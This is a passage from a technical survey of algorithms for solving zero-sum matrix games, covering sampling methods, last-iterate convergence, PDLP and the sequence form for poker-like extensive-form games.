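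These advantages shrink when constants are included. With the parameters that Carmon and colleagues prescribe, the dense game takes 261 outer rounds of 200,000 sampled steps each, or about 1.1 trillion multiplications. The bound for mirror prox, with its constants and logarithms, is 7.4 trillion, so the advantage is a factor of about 6 instead of 71. Both numbers are upper bounds, so the true ratio on a particular matrix could be larger or smaller.

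### Sparse rows and single entries

The sampling methods above take m + n operations per step even if the sampled row has only ten nonzeros. Such a row changes the unscaled weights of only ten actions, and the probabilities of the other actions change only through rescaling. The algorithm can store the unscaled weights as the leaves of a binary tree in which each node holds the sum of the leaves below it, so changing one weight or drawing one action involves only about log n nodes. If no row or column has more than s nonzeros, a step takes on the order of s operations, up to a logarithmic factor, instead of m + n.

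In 2020 Carmon and colleagues went further and sampled one entry at a time. To estimate Aᵀy, their algorithm draws row i with probability yᵢ, then draws entry j of that row with probability proportional to Aᵢⱼ². The estimate is zero except in position j, where it equals the squared length of row i divided by Aᵢⱼ. Its expected value in each position j is Σᵢ yᵢAᵢⱼ, the jth entry of Aᵀy, so this estimate is also unbiased.

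Small entries can produce large estimates. If a row has squared length 2, an entry of 0.01 produces an estimate of 200, although the algorithm draws it only once in 20,000 times. The proof for multiplicative weights tolerates this because it only requires a bound on the sum of xⱼ times the squared loss of action j, in which an error matters little if the player hardly uses the action. A bound based on the largest entry of the estimate would be useless. The expected value of the sum is Σ yᵢ·(squared length of row i), which is at most C², where C is the largest Euclidean length of any row or column. The proof also requires η times each loss to lie between −1 and 1, so the algorithm clips larger values. The resulting bias is no larger than a term already in the bound.

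A run takes about C²/ε² steps, each in nearly constant time, after one pass over the matrix to prepare the sampling. Variance reduction lowers the total time to nnz(A) + √nnz(A)·C/ε. This is difficult to achieve because every step of the variance-reduced method includes the anchor payoffs and the pull towards the anchor, which change the weights of all actions. But between sampled changes, the unscaled weight of action j after τ steps has the form aⱼ·exp((1 − κ^τ)·bⱼ), with fixed aⱼ, bⱼ and κ. Carmon and colleagues replace the exponential with its Taylor series. The sums of aⱼbⱼ^q over all actions do not depend on τ, so the algorithm computes them once and then gets the total weight at any step from a logarithmic number of terms.

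A third game, which is nearly sparse, shows when this helps. Each row and column has one entry of 1, and all other entries are 0.01 or −0.01. The game has 10⁸ nonzeros, like the dense game, but its C is only 1.41. By comparison, C is 100 for the dense game and √10 for the sparse game if their nonzero entries are all 1 or −1.

| Method | Operations for L = 1 | Dense | Sparse | Nearly sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
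| sparse rows and columns | s/ε² | 10¹⁰ | 10⁷ | 10¹⁰ |
| the same with variance reduction | nnz(A) + √(nnz(A)·s)/ε | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 1.1 × 10⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁹ |
| single entries | nnz(A) + C²/ε² | 10¹⁰ | 10⁷ | 10⁸ |
| the same with variance reduction | nnz(A) + √nnz(A)·C/ε | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 1.1 × 10⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁸ |

In the sparse game, using the sparsity of the rows and columns lowers the count for variance reduction from 4.5 × 10⁷ to 1.1 × 10⁶. Using single entries brings no further gain in the sparse or dense game, because all nonzeros have the same size. In the nearly sparse game, it cuts the time by a factor of ten, and reading the matrix once takes almost all of the remaining time.

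The norm that matters depends on the strategy sets and on how the algorithm reads the matrix:

| Minimiser's set, maximiser's set | Full products | Rows and columns | Single entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| simplex, simplex | largest entry | largest entry | longest row or column |
| ball, simplex | longest row | longest row | largest row sum or Frobenius norm, whichever is larger |
| ball, ball | spectral norm | Frobenius norm | root of the summed squares of the row sums or column sums, whichever is larger |

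Entries and sums here are in absolute value. With a Euclidean ball, the relevant ratio is a row's sum divided by its Euclidean norm, which ranges from 1 for a row with a single nonzero entry to √n for a row of equal entries. In the nearly sparse game, the rows have a ratio of about 71, and the maximum is 100, so a matrix that is nearly sparse for two simplices can be close to dense for balls.

When both strategy sets are balls, sampling has another disadvantage. The Frobenius norm of the matrix can be much larger than its spectral norm, so mirror prox may be faster. But if the matrix has no negative entries, sampling single entries with variance reduction still improves on full matrix-vector products by a factor of √(nnz(A)/(m + n)), whether or not the matrix is sparse.

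### A faster method for one player

These methods all update both players' strategies together. The method in *A Whole New Ball Game* (Carmon, Jambulapati and colleagues, 2023) instead minimises over x alone. As in Nesterov's smoothing, it replaces the largest entry of Ax with a softmax, whose gradient is Aᵀp for a distribution p over the rows of A. A row drawn from p is an unbiased estimate of this gradient, but computing p exactly requires all of Ax.

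The method avoids this by working within a small ball around a reference point. It keeps approximate values of all the payoffs, draws a row from the distribution they imply, computes that row's payoff exactly in n operations, and accepts or rejects the draw to correct the error. The accepted rows have exactly the distribution p, so later queries don't depend on the random errors in the stored approximations. Such dependence could invalidate the guarantee for those approximations.

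Suppose the balls have radius r. An accelerated outer loop needs about r^(−2/3) of them. For each ball, the method spends mn operations on exact payoffs at the centre and about m·r²/ε² on the approximations inside. With r = ε√n the two costs are equal, and their total over all balls is of order m(n/ε)^(2/3). The sampled steps number about 1/ε² over the whole run and take n operations each, so the running time is

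m(n/ε)^(2/3) + mn + n/ε².

This improves on the earlier first-order methods when the maximiser has more actions than the minimiser, n is below 1/ε², and √n is below mε. In the dense example, the last term alone is 10¹⁰, so variance reduction is faster.

Interior-point methods limit the gain further. Ignoring logarithms, the best bounds Carmon and colleagues list for them on two simplices are mn + min(m, n)^(5/2) and max(m, n)^ω, where ω, about 2.37, is the exponent of matrix multiplication. At ε = 1/√m, the new method's main term is smaller than variance reduction's by a factor of (m/n)^(1/6), but the new method beats interior-point methods only if n is above m^(8/11). With a million rows, n must be at least about 23,000, so the gain over variance reduction is less than a factor of two, and logarithmic factors could easily cancel it.

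The interior-point bounds are theoretical, and Jambulapati and Tian remark that practical implementations of these solvers did not exist in 2023. The bound max(m, n)^ω gives 3 × 10⁹ operations for the dense game at any accuracy, so in theory interior-point methods need fewer operations than variance reduction once ε falls below about 0.0005.

The matvec methods of 2025 and 2026 do not change this comparison. Even if we ignore the computation between queries, the running time of the 2026 method of Karmarkar and colleagues is nnz(A)·ε^(−2/3). In the dense game, this is 2 × 10⁹ at ε = 0.01, compared with 2.4 × 10⁸ for variance reduction. It falls below the variance-reduction bound only when ε is below about 3 × 10⁻⁶, where interior-point methods have the better bound. In the sparse game at ε = 0.001, it is 10⁷, compared with 1.1 × 10⁶ for variance reduction with sparse rows.

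### Recovering the other player's strategy

The 2023 method returns a good x but no y. The maximiser's best reply to x can be a poor choice of y. In the game with payoff xy, with x and y between −1 and 1, the equilibrium is (0, 0), but the best reply to x = 0.01 is y = 1, against which the minimiser can gain 1 by playing x = −1.

*Extracting Dual Solutions via Primal Optimizers* (Carmon, Jambulapati and colleagues, 2024) makes the reply stable by subtracting a penalty λ·V(c, y) from the payoff, where V(c, y) is the divergence from a chosen centre c to y. In the example, with c = 0 and a penalty of 0.1·y²/2, the best reply to x = 0.01 falls from 1 to 0.1. In general, if x is within δ of optimal for the minimiser in the penalised game, then V(y′, y*) ≤ δ/λ, where y′ is the best reply to x and y* is the maximiser's optimal strategy, both in that game.

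A single penalty must be of order ε, or the penalised game has the wrong solution. With a penalty that small, the reply is accurate enough only if δ is of order ε³, which is 10⁻⁹ when ε is 0.001. The 2024 method therefore adds penalties in rounds. Each round solves the current game for x, computes the maximiser's reply, and adds a new penalty centred at that reply, with about twice the weight of the last one. Because the reply is within δ/λ of the current optimum, the new penalty lowers the payoff at that optimum by at most about 2λ·δ/λ = 2δ, however large λ is. The penalties can therefore grow until the last reply is accurate, and the solution stays nearly optimal for the original game.

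Both the number of rounds and the extra accuracy each round needs are logarithmic, so the running time stays the same up to logarithmic factors. These factors are large in practice. For 10,000 actions and ε = 0.001, the proof uses 34 rounds, each with an error 136 times smaller than ε, which multiplies the n/ε² term of the running time by about 630,000.

For two simplices, swapping the players in the same result gives a new bound of n(m/ε)^(2/3) + mn + m/ε² for the minimiser. The bound is useful when the minimiser has more actions than the maximiser, where the 2023 method has no advantage.

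### Box-simplex games and area convexity

In a box-simplex game, where the minimiser picks numbers between −1 and 1, sparsity makes each matrix-vector product faster and lowers L, the largest row sum of |A|. A row with 10,000 entries of size 1 gives L = 10,000, whereas a row with ten of them gives L = 10. Jambulapati and Tian's algorithm takes on the order of nnz(A)·L·log m/ε operations, where m is the number of rows. If all rows have the same form and m/ε = 10⁷, this is 10¹⁵ for the dense matrix and 10⁹ for the sparse one, ignoring the logarithm. In graph problems, each row often describes one edge and has entries of size 1 only for its two endpoints, so L is 2 whatever the size of the graph.

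The proof rests on area convexity, Sherman's substitute for strong convexity. Let z, w and z′ be the current point, the look-ahead point and the next point of mirror prox, let c be their average, and let g be the gradient map. The condition is that

η⟨g(w) − g(z), w − z′⟩ ≤ r(z) + r(w) + r(z′) − 3r(c)

for every choice of the three points. For the payoff xy, the inner product on the left is, up to its sign, twice the area of the triangle with these corners. If the three points differ only in the minimiser's strategy, the left side is zero, and ordinary convexity of r is enough. The function may therefore be almost flat along the box, which keeps its range small.

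With L scaled to 1, Jambulapati and Tian use

r(x, y) = Σ (|A|ᵀy)ⱼ·xⱼ² + 2 Σ yᵢ log yᵢ.

The weight on xⱼ² is small when the maximiser rarely plays a row that involves column j, but then changes in xⱼ also have little effect on the payoff. The function r has range at most 1 + 2 log m and satisfies the condition with η = 1/3. The right side of the condition is at most V(z, w) + V(z, z′), so a telescoping argument like the one for mirror prox works, with a move half as long as the look-ahead step.

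Optimal transport is the problem of moving goods from k sources to k destinations at the lowest total cost. In its box-simplex form, the matrix has one row for each source-destination pair and two nonzeros per row, and the payoff also has linear terms for the costs and the amounts. The running time is k² log k/ε if no unit cost exceeds 1. Earlier bounds for comparable methods were k² log k/ε² and k^(5/2)·√(log k)/ε. For k = 10,000 and ε = 0.001, the new bound is lower than the first by a factor of 1,000 and the second by about 33, again ignoring constants.

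## Proofs that depend on the game: linear convergence and the last iterate

The bounds so far hold for every game of a given size and scale, so the worst such game determines them. On a fixed game, several methods eventually converge much faster. They need a number of steps proportional to log(1/ε), so each further digit of accuracy takes the same number of steps, which is called linear convergence. It usually comes with convergence of the last iterate, so the players can use their latest strategies instead of an average. This saves memory in a large game because, as Li and Huang point out, a solver that uses the average has to store and update it as a second copy of the strategy. But the number of steps per digit depends on the payoff matrix and can be huge.

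### The scalar game and its singular values

In the unconstrained game with payoff xy, each step of size η multiplies the squared distance to the equilibrium by 1 + η² under gradient descent-ascent and by 1 − η² + η⁴ under extragradient. With η = 1/2 and a start at distance 1, gradient descent-ascent is about 70,000 from the equilibrium after 100 steps, while extragradient is about 0.00003 from it. The last iterate of extragradient therefore converges linearly in this game.

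If the payoff is σxy with σ > 0, the two factors become 1 + η²σ² and 1 − η²σ² + η⁴σ⁴. These factors also apply to games with payoff yᵀAx, where x and y are unconstrained vectors and A is square and invertible, because a change of coordinates splits the payoff into separate scalar games, one for each singular value σ of A. Extragradient shrinks the error in all of them if η is below 1 divided by the largest singular value, but the smallest singular value determines the speed. Suppose the singular values range from 0.01 to 1 and η = 1/2. One more digit of accuracy takes 22 steps in the direction with σ = 1 and about 184,000 in the direction with σ = 0.01. In general, the number of steps per digit grows with the square of the ratio between the largest and smallest singular values. Liang and Stokes proved in 2019 that optimistic gradient descent also converges linearly in these games, according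 to *Online Learning* (2019).

### Multiplicative weights moves away from the equilibrium

On simplices, multiplicative weights has the same defect as gradient descent-ascent. Suppose a game has an equilibrium (x*, y*) in which both players use every action. Every row then pays the value v against x*, and every column costs v against y*. We measure the distance from the current strategies to this equilibrium by the divergence

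Σ x*ⱼ log(x*ⱼ/xⱼ) + Σ y*ᵢ log(y*ᵢ/yᵢ).

If the minimiser's losses are ℓ = Aᵀy, one update changes the first sum by η⟨x*, ℓ⟩ + log Σ xⱼ exp(−ηℓⱼ). The logarithm is concave, so the second term is at least −η⟨x, ℓ⟩. The same argument applies to the maximiser. Adding the two changes, we find that the divergence rises by at least

η(yᵀAx* − y*ᵀAx) = η(v − v) = 0.

The divergence strictly increases unless the players are already at an equilibrium. In the game with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), suppose the minimiser starts at (3/4, 1/4), the maximiser starts at (1/2, 1/2), and η = 1/2. The divergence rises from 0.144 to 0.175 after one round and to 0.209 after two. With a smaller η, it still rises, but more slowly.

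Wei, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Last-iterate Convergence in Constrained Saddle-point Optimization*, proved that the last iterate of optimistic multiplicative weights converges linearly in every matrix game with a unique equilibrium and payoffs between −1 and 1, for any constant step size up to 1/8. In their proof, the divergence first falls like 1/t, and the linear phase begins once the players are close to the equilibrium.

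### The error bound on polytopes

A simplex has edges and corners, and a game may have many equilibria, so singular values alone no longer describe the convergence. A more general condition is that the duality gap grows at least in proportion to the distance from the set of equilibria. In other words, there is a number c > 0 such that

gap(x, y) ≥ c · (distance from (x, y) to the nearest equilibrium)

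for every pair of strategies. This is an error bound, and the literature also calls the property sharpness.

Every bilinear game on polytopes has such a c. The gap is the largest value of y′ᵀAx − yᵀAx′ over all replies x′ and y′. Some corner of each polytope is always a best reply, so the gap is the maximum of finitely many linear functions of (x, y). Its graph consists of finitely many flat faces that rise from the set of equilibria, so one slope is the smallest.

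Paul Tseng used an error bound in 1995 to prove linear convergence for the extragradient method. Wei and colleagues extended the result to optimistic gradient descent-ascent. They use a closely related condition, metric subregularity. With z = (x, y) and g the gradient map, it requires that

max over z′ of ⟨g(z), z − z′⟩/‖z − z′‖ ≥ C · (distance from z to the nearest equilibrium).

The inner product equals y′ᵀAx − yᵀAx′, which is the gap when x′ is a best reply to y and y′ is a best reply to x. C is therefore at least c/D, where D is the largest distance between two strategy pairs.

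The proof starts from the same inequality as the proof for mirror prox, but keeps the negative terms that average-iterate proofs usually drop. Because of these terms, the squared distance to the equilibria falls in every round by roughly the squared length of the step. Metric subregularity rules out short steps far from equilibrium, because a projected gradient step is short only if no direction inside the strategy set offers much improvement. The squared step length is at least a constant times η²C² times the squared distance, so the squared distance shrinks by a fixed factor per round. With step size η = 1/(8L), where L is the spectral norm of A, that factor is 1/(1 + C²/(324L²)). Reaching accuracy ε therefore takes on the order of (L/C)² · log(1/ε) steps.

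This result doesn't require a unique equilibrium or a good starting point, but it does require strategy sets with flat sides. Wei and colleagues construct a bilinear game on a set with a curved boundary in which the distance to equilibrium shrinks no faster than 1/t. On random 32-by-32 matrix games, they found that optimistic gradient descent-ascent converged faster than optimistic multiplicative weights when each used a well-chosen constant step size. The average-iterate bounds suggest the opposite ranking for large games on simplices.

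### Restarts

The average iterate usually can't converge linearly, because the early strategies keep a weight of order 1/T. To remove them, the method restarts after some number of steps, taking the current average as its new starting point and averaging only the iterates that follow.

The calculation is short for Euclidean mirror prox. Start at z₀ and take T steps. The convergence proof bounds T times the gap of the average by

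(L/2)(‖z₀ − u‖² − ‖z_T − u‖²) for the worst strategy pair u.

The difference of squares is at most 2D‖z₀ − z_T‖. No step increases the distance to any equilibrium, so ‖z₀ − z_T‖ is at most twice the distance from z₀ to the nearest one, which by the error bound is at most gap(z₀)/c. Hence

gap(average) ≤ (2LD/(cT)) · gap(z₀).

After T = 4LD/c steps the gap has halved. On two simplices D = 2, so a run with restarts needs about (8L/c) · log₂(gap(z₀)/ε) steps. This number grows with L/c, whereas the bound for optimistic gradient descent-ascent without restarts grows with the square of L/C. Running the method doesn't require the value of c either, because it can compute the gap of the average and restart as soon as this gap is half its value at the last restart.

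Andrew Gilpin, Javier Peña and Tuomas Sandholm proved a bound of this form for matrix games in 2012. They restarted Nesterov's smoothing method repeatedly, reducing the amount of smoothing each time. Wei and colleagues credit them with a simpler proof of the error bound on simplices, and note that it extends to all polytopes.

### Primal-dual hybrid gradient and PDLP

The most widely used software built on restarts solves linear programs. Its base method is primal-dual hybrid gradient (PDHG), also known as the Chambolle–Pock method. In the notation for games, one step is:

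1. Let x′ be the point of X closest to x − ηAᵀy.
2. Let y′ be the point of Y closest to y + ηA(2x′ − x).

PDHG would become alternating gradient descent-ascent if its second line used x′ instead of the extrapolated point 2x′ − x. In the scalar game, the iterates of the alternating method stay on an ellipse, while those of PDHG spiral inwards because each step multiplies x² + y² − 2ηxy by exactly 1 − η². With η = 1/2 this factor is 0.75, compared with 0.8125 for the squared distance under extragradient. Each PDHG step also uses only one product with A and one with Aᵀ, where extragradient uses two of each.

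PDHG also converges linearly on some problems beyond games. In *Contractivity and linear convergence in bilinear saddle-point problems*, Dirren, Bianchi and colleagues (2025) proved this for payoffs with extra terms f(x) and g(y), under conditions on the rank of A, even when neither function is strongly convex. In *On Linear Convergence in Smooth Convex-Concave Bilinearly-Coupled Saddle-Point Optimization*, Borodich, Gasnikov and Kovalev (2025) found matching upper and lower bounds on the number of gradient evaluations and matrix-vector products for smooth f and g.

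PDLP applies PDHG to the saddle-point form of a linear program. If the program's variables are unbounded, the duality gap can be infinite, and the solver then can't use it to decide when to restart. David Applegate and colleagues therefore introduced a normalised gap in 2023, calculated using only replies within a certain radius of the current point and then divided by that radius. According to *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions*, the solver also rescales the rows and columns of the matrix and detects problems that have no solution. Rescaling changes both L and the error bound.

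PDLP solved eight of eleven large linear programs within six days on a single machine; Gurobi's interior-point code solved three of the eleven. PDLP's solutions violated the constraints by less than 10⁻⁸, but a problem counted as solved with an optimality gap of up to 1%. The test therefore shows that PDLP can handle problems whose factorisations do not fit in memory, but it is weaker evidence that PDLP converges quickly to high accuracy.

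PDLP also suits graphics processors (GPUs) because it spends most of its time on matrix-vector products. The GPU survey measured how much faster a GPU was than an ordinary processor on 383 benchmark problems. For matrix-vector products, the speedup grew with the number of nonzeros. For the factorisations in interior-point methods, the speedup was smaller on average and depended on the pattern of the nonzeros.

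### A 2-by-2 family with an arbitrarily bad constant

The constant c can be tiny even when the game is small and its payoffs are moderate. Consider the following game for a small δ > 0:

| | column 1 | column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **row 1** | 1/2 + δ | 0 |
| **row 2** | 1/2 | 1 |

Its only equilibrium is x* = (1/(1+δ), δ/(1+δ)) and y* = (1/(2+2δ), (1+2δ)/(2+2δ)). For small δ, the minimiser almost always plays column 1, and the maximiser plays the two rows about equally often. If the minimiser plays x* and the maximiser plays row 1 with probability y₁ < y₁*, the gap is δ(y₁* − y₁) and the distance to the equilibrium is √2 · (y₁* − y₁), so c is at most δ/√2.

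With δ = 0.001, a maximiser who never plays row 1 is 0.7 away from the equilibrium, but the gap is only 0.0005. The spectral norm is about 1.14, so the restart bound is at least 12,900 steps per halving of the gap. The general bound for mirror prox guarantees a gap of at most 0.01 after 139 steps. The linear guarantee is better only for gaps below roughly 10⁻⁵, and this threshold falls as δ shrinks.

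Such games are fragile, because the two payoffs in column 1 have to be almost equal. A random error of size 0.1 in each payoff would usually make them differ by about 0.1. *Convergence of log(1/ε) for Gradient-Based Algorithms in Zero-Sum Games* (2024) extends this observation to games of any size. It proves that if every payoff receives random noise of size s, then with high probability several gradient-based methods need a number of steps polynomial in the number of actions, 1/s and log(1/ε). This may explain good performance on games with measured payoffs. It is less relevant to games such as poker, where the rules fix many payoffs at equal values or at zero.

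### Algorithms that never discount old payoffs

*Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms* (Cai, Kroer and colleagues, 2024) uses the same 2-by-2 family to separate two groups of methods with similar average-iterate rates. Optimistic multiplicative weights never discounts old losses in its running totals, so on this family the totals can take a very long time to reverse.

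Row 2 pays 1 − (1+δ)x₁ more than row 1, where x₁ is the probability of column 1. This difference can be as large as 1 but never falls below −δ. From a uniform start, play goes through three stages:

1. Row 2 is better, so the maximiser moves towards it. That makes column 1 cheaper, and the minimiser moves almost entirely to column 1. By then y₁ is below 1/2 by a constant amount.
2. Row 1 is now better, but by at most δ per round. The maximiser needs on the order of 1/(ηδ) rounds to bring y₁ back to its equilibrium value. Column 1 stays cheaper throughout, so its total lead over column 2 also grows to the order of 1/(ηδ).
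3. Once y₁ passes its equilibrium value, column 2 becomes cheaper. The minimiser nevertheless stays on column 1 until the accumulated lead has gone, which takes on the order of 1/(ηδ) more rounds. Meanwhile y₁ keeps rising until it exceeds 1/2 by a constant.

The third stage ends after a number of rounds that grows without limit as δ shrinks, and the gap at that point is at least a fixed constant. So no bound that depends only on m, n and T, and tends to zero as T grows, can hold for the gap of the last iterate in all games. Cai and colleagues proved this for constant step sizes and for several regularisers besides entropy, including the squared length when the player applies it to the sum of all losses. They conjecture that shrinking step sizes do not help. In their simulations, an adaptive step size made the cycles smaller but slower.

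Optimistic gradient descent-ascent avoids the problem because it starts each step from the last projected point. While the minimiser is at x₁ = 1, further steps towards column 1 have no effect, since the projection returns the player to the same corner. The player can leave as soon as column 2 has a lower expected payoff than column 1. The gap of the algorithm's last iterate is at most p/√T, where p is a polynomial in the number of actions, and the bound does not otherwise depend on the game.

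The lower bound does not contradict the linear rate that Wei and colleagues proved for optimistic multiplicative weights, because the constant in that rate depends on the game. It also leaves the 1/T rate of the average untouched. In fact, players can turn that average into a last iterate, as *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) shows. Each player runs an algorithm privately but plays the running average of its outputs. The minimiser then observes Aᵀȳₜ, where ȳₜ is the average of the maximiser's private outputs, and recovers the payoffs against the latest output yₜ from

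Aᵀyₜ = t · Aᵀȳₜ − (t − 1) · Aᵀȳₜ₋₁.

The private algorithms receive the same payoffs as in ordinary play, but the players now play the averages of the algorithms' strategies. With optimistic multiplicative weights, the last iterate has a gap of at most 2L(log n + log m)/T. Two players who cooperate and see exact payoffs can therefore obtain a good last iterate as easily as a good average. This argument alone does not give linear convergence.

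### Why IREG-PRM+ converges linearly

Regret matching+ and its predictive version can cycle forever in a 3-by-3 game, and earlier proofs of linear convergence for methods of this kind needed restarts or a modified game. IREG-PRM+, the variant of predictive regret matching+ in which the length of the regret vector never decreases, converged linearly in experiments without restarts or a modified game, and Li and Huang explain why.

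Because this length also has an upper bound, it converges to a finite limit for each player. Li and Huang call this norm saturation. The step size is the inverse of the length, so it converges too. The look-ahead and played strategies also approach each other, which can happen only near equilibria, so the gap of the last iterate tends to zero in every matrix game.

The strategies might still keep moving among several equilibria. To exclude this, Li and Huang adapt an argument by Nguyen and colleagues for alternating updates. For any equilibrium (x*, y*), they add the inner product of x* with the minimiser's regret vector to that of y* with the maximiser's. This sum never decreases and is bounded, so it converges. If the strategies keep returning close to one particular equilibrium, the regret vectors in those rounds point almost exactly towards it, so its sum is close to the largest value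 that the vectors' lengths allow. Because the sum converges, it must be close to that maximum in all late rounds. The regret vectors then always point towards this equilibrium, and the strategies converge to it.

The speed has a closed form if the equilibrium is unique. Let B be the payoff matrix restricted to the actions in use at equilibrium, with the value of the game subtracted from every entry. Let η be the limiting step size, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the two players' total regrets. Close to equilibrium, the unused actions drop out after one round. Each nonzero singular value σ of B then contributes a factor of

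√(1 − η²σ² + η⁴σ⁴)

per round, and the largest of these factors determines the rate. This is the same factor by which extragradient shrinks the distance in the scalar game σxy. All the factors are below 1 if η times the largest singular value is below 1.

Li and Huang tested the formula on 216 random games with 5, 20 or 50 actions per player. The limit was clear enough to measure in 184 of them. In those games, the product of η and the largest singular value was always below 1, with a median of 0.79 and a maximum of 0.9985. The other runs reached a gap of exactly zero. In the 155 games where they could fit a rate to the gap's decline, the median ratio between the predicted and measured rates was 1.000, and four fifths of the ratios lay between 0.984 and 1.016.

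The theorem doesn't prove that η always ends up small enough, but a limit where the product is too large is unstable. In a family of 3-by-3 games built to reach such limits, all 240 slightly perturbed runs moved away from them and settled at limits that met the condition.

The formula also worked on games with more than one equilibrium, where the theorem does not apply. The last column of the table below follows from the factor per round.

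| Game, written as one matrix | Size | Factor per round | Rounds per digit of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blotto with 5 troops | 21 × 21 | 0.8993 | 22 |
| Kuhn poker | 27 × 64 | 0.9499 | 45 |
| Goofspiel with 4 cards | 7,808 × 7,808 | 0.9897 | 223 |
| Blotto with 10 troops | 66 × 66 | 0.9977 | 1,018 |

In Blotto, players divide troops among battlefields, and Goofspiel is a bidding game with cards. The 66-by-66 game needs more than four times as many rounds per digit as a game with over a hundred times as many actions, so size does not predict the final rate well. The singular values of B predict it better, but we can compute them only after finding the equilibrium. Li and Huang also do not establish how large the regret vectors become in a given game, and that size determines η. The rate is also local, so it does not limit how long the players take to get close to the equilibrium.

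### One noisy payoff per round

All of these results assume that each player sees the exact expected payoff of every action. If the players instead draw one action each and see only a noisy payoff for that pair, a setting known as bandit feedback, the last iterate converges much more slowly than the average. Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025), in *The Harder Path*, showed why with the game

| | column 1 | column 2 |
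|---|---|---|
| **row 1** | 2/3 − θ | 1/3 |
| **row 2** | 1/3 + θ | 2/3 |

where θ is a small number that may be positive or negative. The maximiser's optimal strategy is (1/2, 1/2) for every θ, and against it both columns cost exactly 1/2. The minimiser's optimal strategy depends on θ, but the minimiser can learn nothing about θ while the maximiser plays optimally. If the maximiser deviates by d, the effect of θ on the minimiser's payoffs is only of order dθ, and detecting it takes about 1/(dθ)² rounds. A maximiser who explores freely can keep d large, which gives an error of order t^(−1/2) after t rounds. If every round has to be near-optimal, d can't be much larger than the error θ itself. Then t is of order 1/θ⁴, and the error is of order t^(−1/4).

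The exponent depends on how strict the requirement is. If only the expected gap in each round has to be small, the maximiser can deviate by a large amount with a small probability, and the best rate is t^(−1/3). For a guarantee that holds with high probability, Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier*, reached t^(−1/4) up to logarithmic factors at every round. Their method is mirror descent with −Σ log xⱼ as the regulariser. A player estimates losses from a single observation by dividing the observed loss by the probability of the chosen action, so the estimates for rare actions can be enormous. This regulariser moves the weights of rare actions so little that the estimates do no harm. They did not compute the constants, and expect them to be large in theory.

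In *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^{-1/4}) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems*, Maiti, Zhang and colleagues (2026) obtained the same exponent on general convex compact sets. Their players see the exact payoff of the two mixed strategies, so the result isn't directly comparable. If each player also sees which action the opponent chose, both can estimate the entries of A directly. In *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games*, Hait, Li and colleagues (2026) proved that the last iterate then converges at rate t^(−1/2), as fast as the average.

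## Games played in turns: the sequence form and counterfactual regret minimisation

In poker, players act several times and see only some of the cards. Such a game also has a payoff matrix, with a row or column for each complete plan, but the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of decisions. The sequence form avoids this growth by replacing the simplices with other polytopes, on which the payoff is still bilinear.

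### Game trees and information sets

An extensive-form game is a tree. At each node a player or chance picks a branch, and each leaf, or terminal history, has a payoff. An information set is a group of nodes that the player to move cannot tell apart, for example because they differ only in the opponent's hidden card. The player must choose actions with the same probabilities at all of them, so an information set acts as a single decision point. The methods below assume perfect recall, meaning that players never forget what they have seen or done.

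Kuhn poker is a small example. The deck consists of a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts one chip in the pot and receives one card. The maximiser moves first and either bets one more chip or checks. After a bet, the minimiser folds or calls. After a check, the minimiser either checks too, which leads to a showdown, or bets, and then the maximiser folds or calls. The higher card wins a showdown.

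There are six possible deals and five ways for the betting to go, so the tree has 30 terminal histories. For each card, the maximiser can plan to bet, to check and then fold, or to check and then call, which gives 3³ = 27 complete plans. For each card, the minimiser chooses one of two replies to a check and one of two replies to a bet, which gives 4³ = 64 plans. The resulting 27-by-64 table, the reduced normal form, has 1,728 entries.

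### Sequences instead of plans

A sequence is the list of a player's own decisions on the way to some point in the tree. For each of the three cards, the maximiser has four sequences: bet, check, check-fold and check-call. With the empty sequence, that makes 13. The minimiser also has 13, because for each card it has two possible replies to a check and two to a bet.

The sequence form describes a strategy by one number per sequence, the product of the player's own probabilities along it. If the maximiser bets a king with probability 3/4 and always calls after checking it, the four numbers for the king are 3/4, 1/4, 0 and 1/4. In general, a nonnegative vector y is a valid strategy if y[empty] = 1 and, at every decision point j,

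Σ y[ja] = y[pⱼ],

where the sum runs over the actions a at j, ja is the sequence that ends with a at j, and pⱼ is the sequence that leads to j. Perfect recall ensures that there is only one such pⱼ. These are linear equations, so the valid strategies form a polytope, often called a treeplex.

The probability of reaching a terminal history is the chance probability times the numbers that the maximiser and the minimiser assign to the sequences they played. The expected payoff is therefore yᵀAx, where each terminal history adds its payoff times its chance probability to a single entry of A. For example, if the maximiser bets with a king and the minimiser calls with a queen, the maximiser wins 2 chips. This deal has probability 1/6, so the entry is 2 × 1/6 = 1/3. A 13-by-13 matrix with 30 nonzeros replaces the 1,728-entry table.

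The difference grows quickly with the size of the deck. With ten cards instead of three, each player has 41 sequences and the sequence-form matrix has 450 nonzeros, while the reduced normal form has 59,049 rows and 1,048,576 columns.

The sequence form also gives the right way to average strategies. Suppose the maximiser holds a king. In round 1 it always checks and then calls if the opponent bets. In round 2 it always bets, but its strategy is to fold to a bet if it had checked. The average of the two sequence-form vectors puts 1/2 on check and 1/2 on check-call, so the averaged strategy always calls a bet after checking. Averaging the probabilities at each decision point separately would make the player call only half the time, which changes the payoff.

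A linear program in sequence form is proportional in size to the game tree. *Theoretical and Practical Advances on Smoothing for Extensive-Form Games* (Kroer, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues, 2017) reports that this approach solved Rhode Island hold'em, a poker game with 3.1 billion nodes, after lossless compression to about 50 million nodes.

### Distance-generating functions on a tree

Mirror prox and the excessive gap technique work on any convex compact sets, but each step has to minimise a linear function plus a distance-generating function over the set. With half the squared length, this means projecting onto the treeplex, which is expensive. Samid Hoda and colleagues solved this problem in 2010 by building the function from one simple piece per decision point:

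φ(y) = Σⱼ αⱼ · y[pⱼ] · φⱼ(yⱼ / y[pⱼ]).

The vector yⱼ lists the numbers y[ja] at decision point j, so yⱼ / y[pⱼ] is the player's probability distribution there. The local function φⱼ can be negative entropy or half the squared length, and αⱼ is a positive weight. The full expression is a dilated distance-generating function. The factor y[pⱼ] scales each local term by the probability that the player's own actions lead to j.

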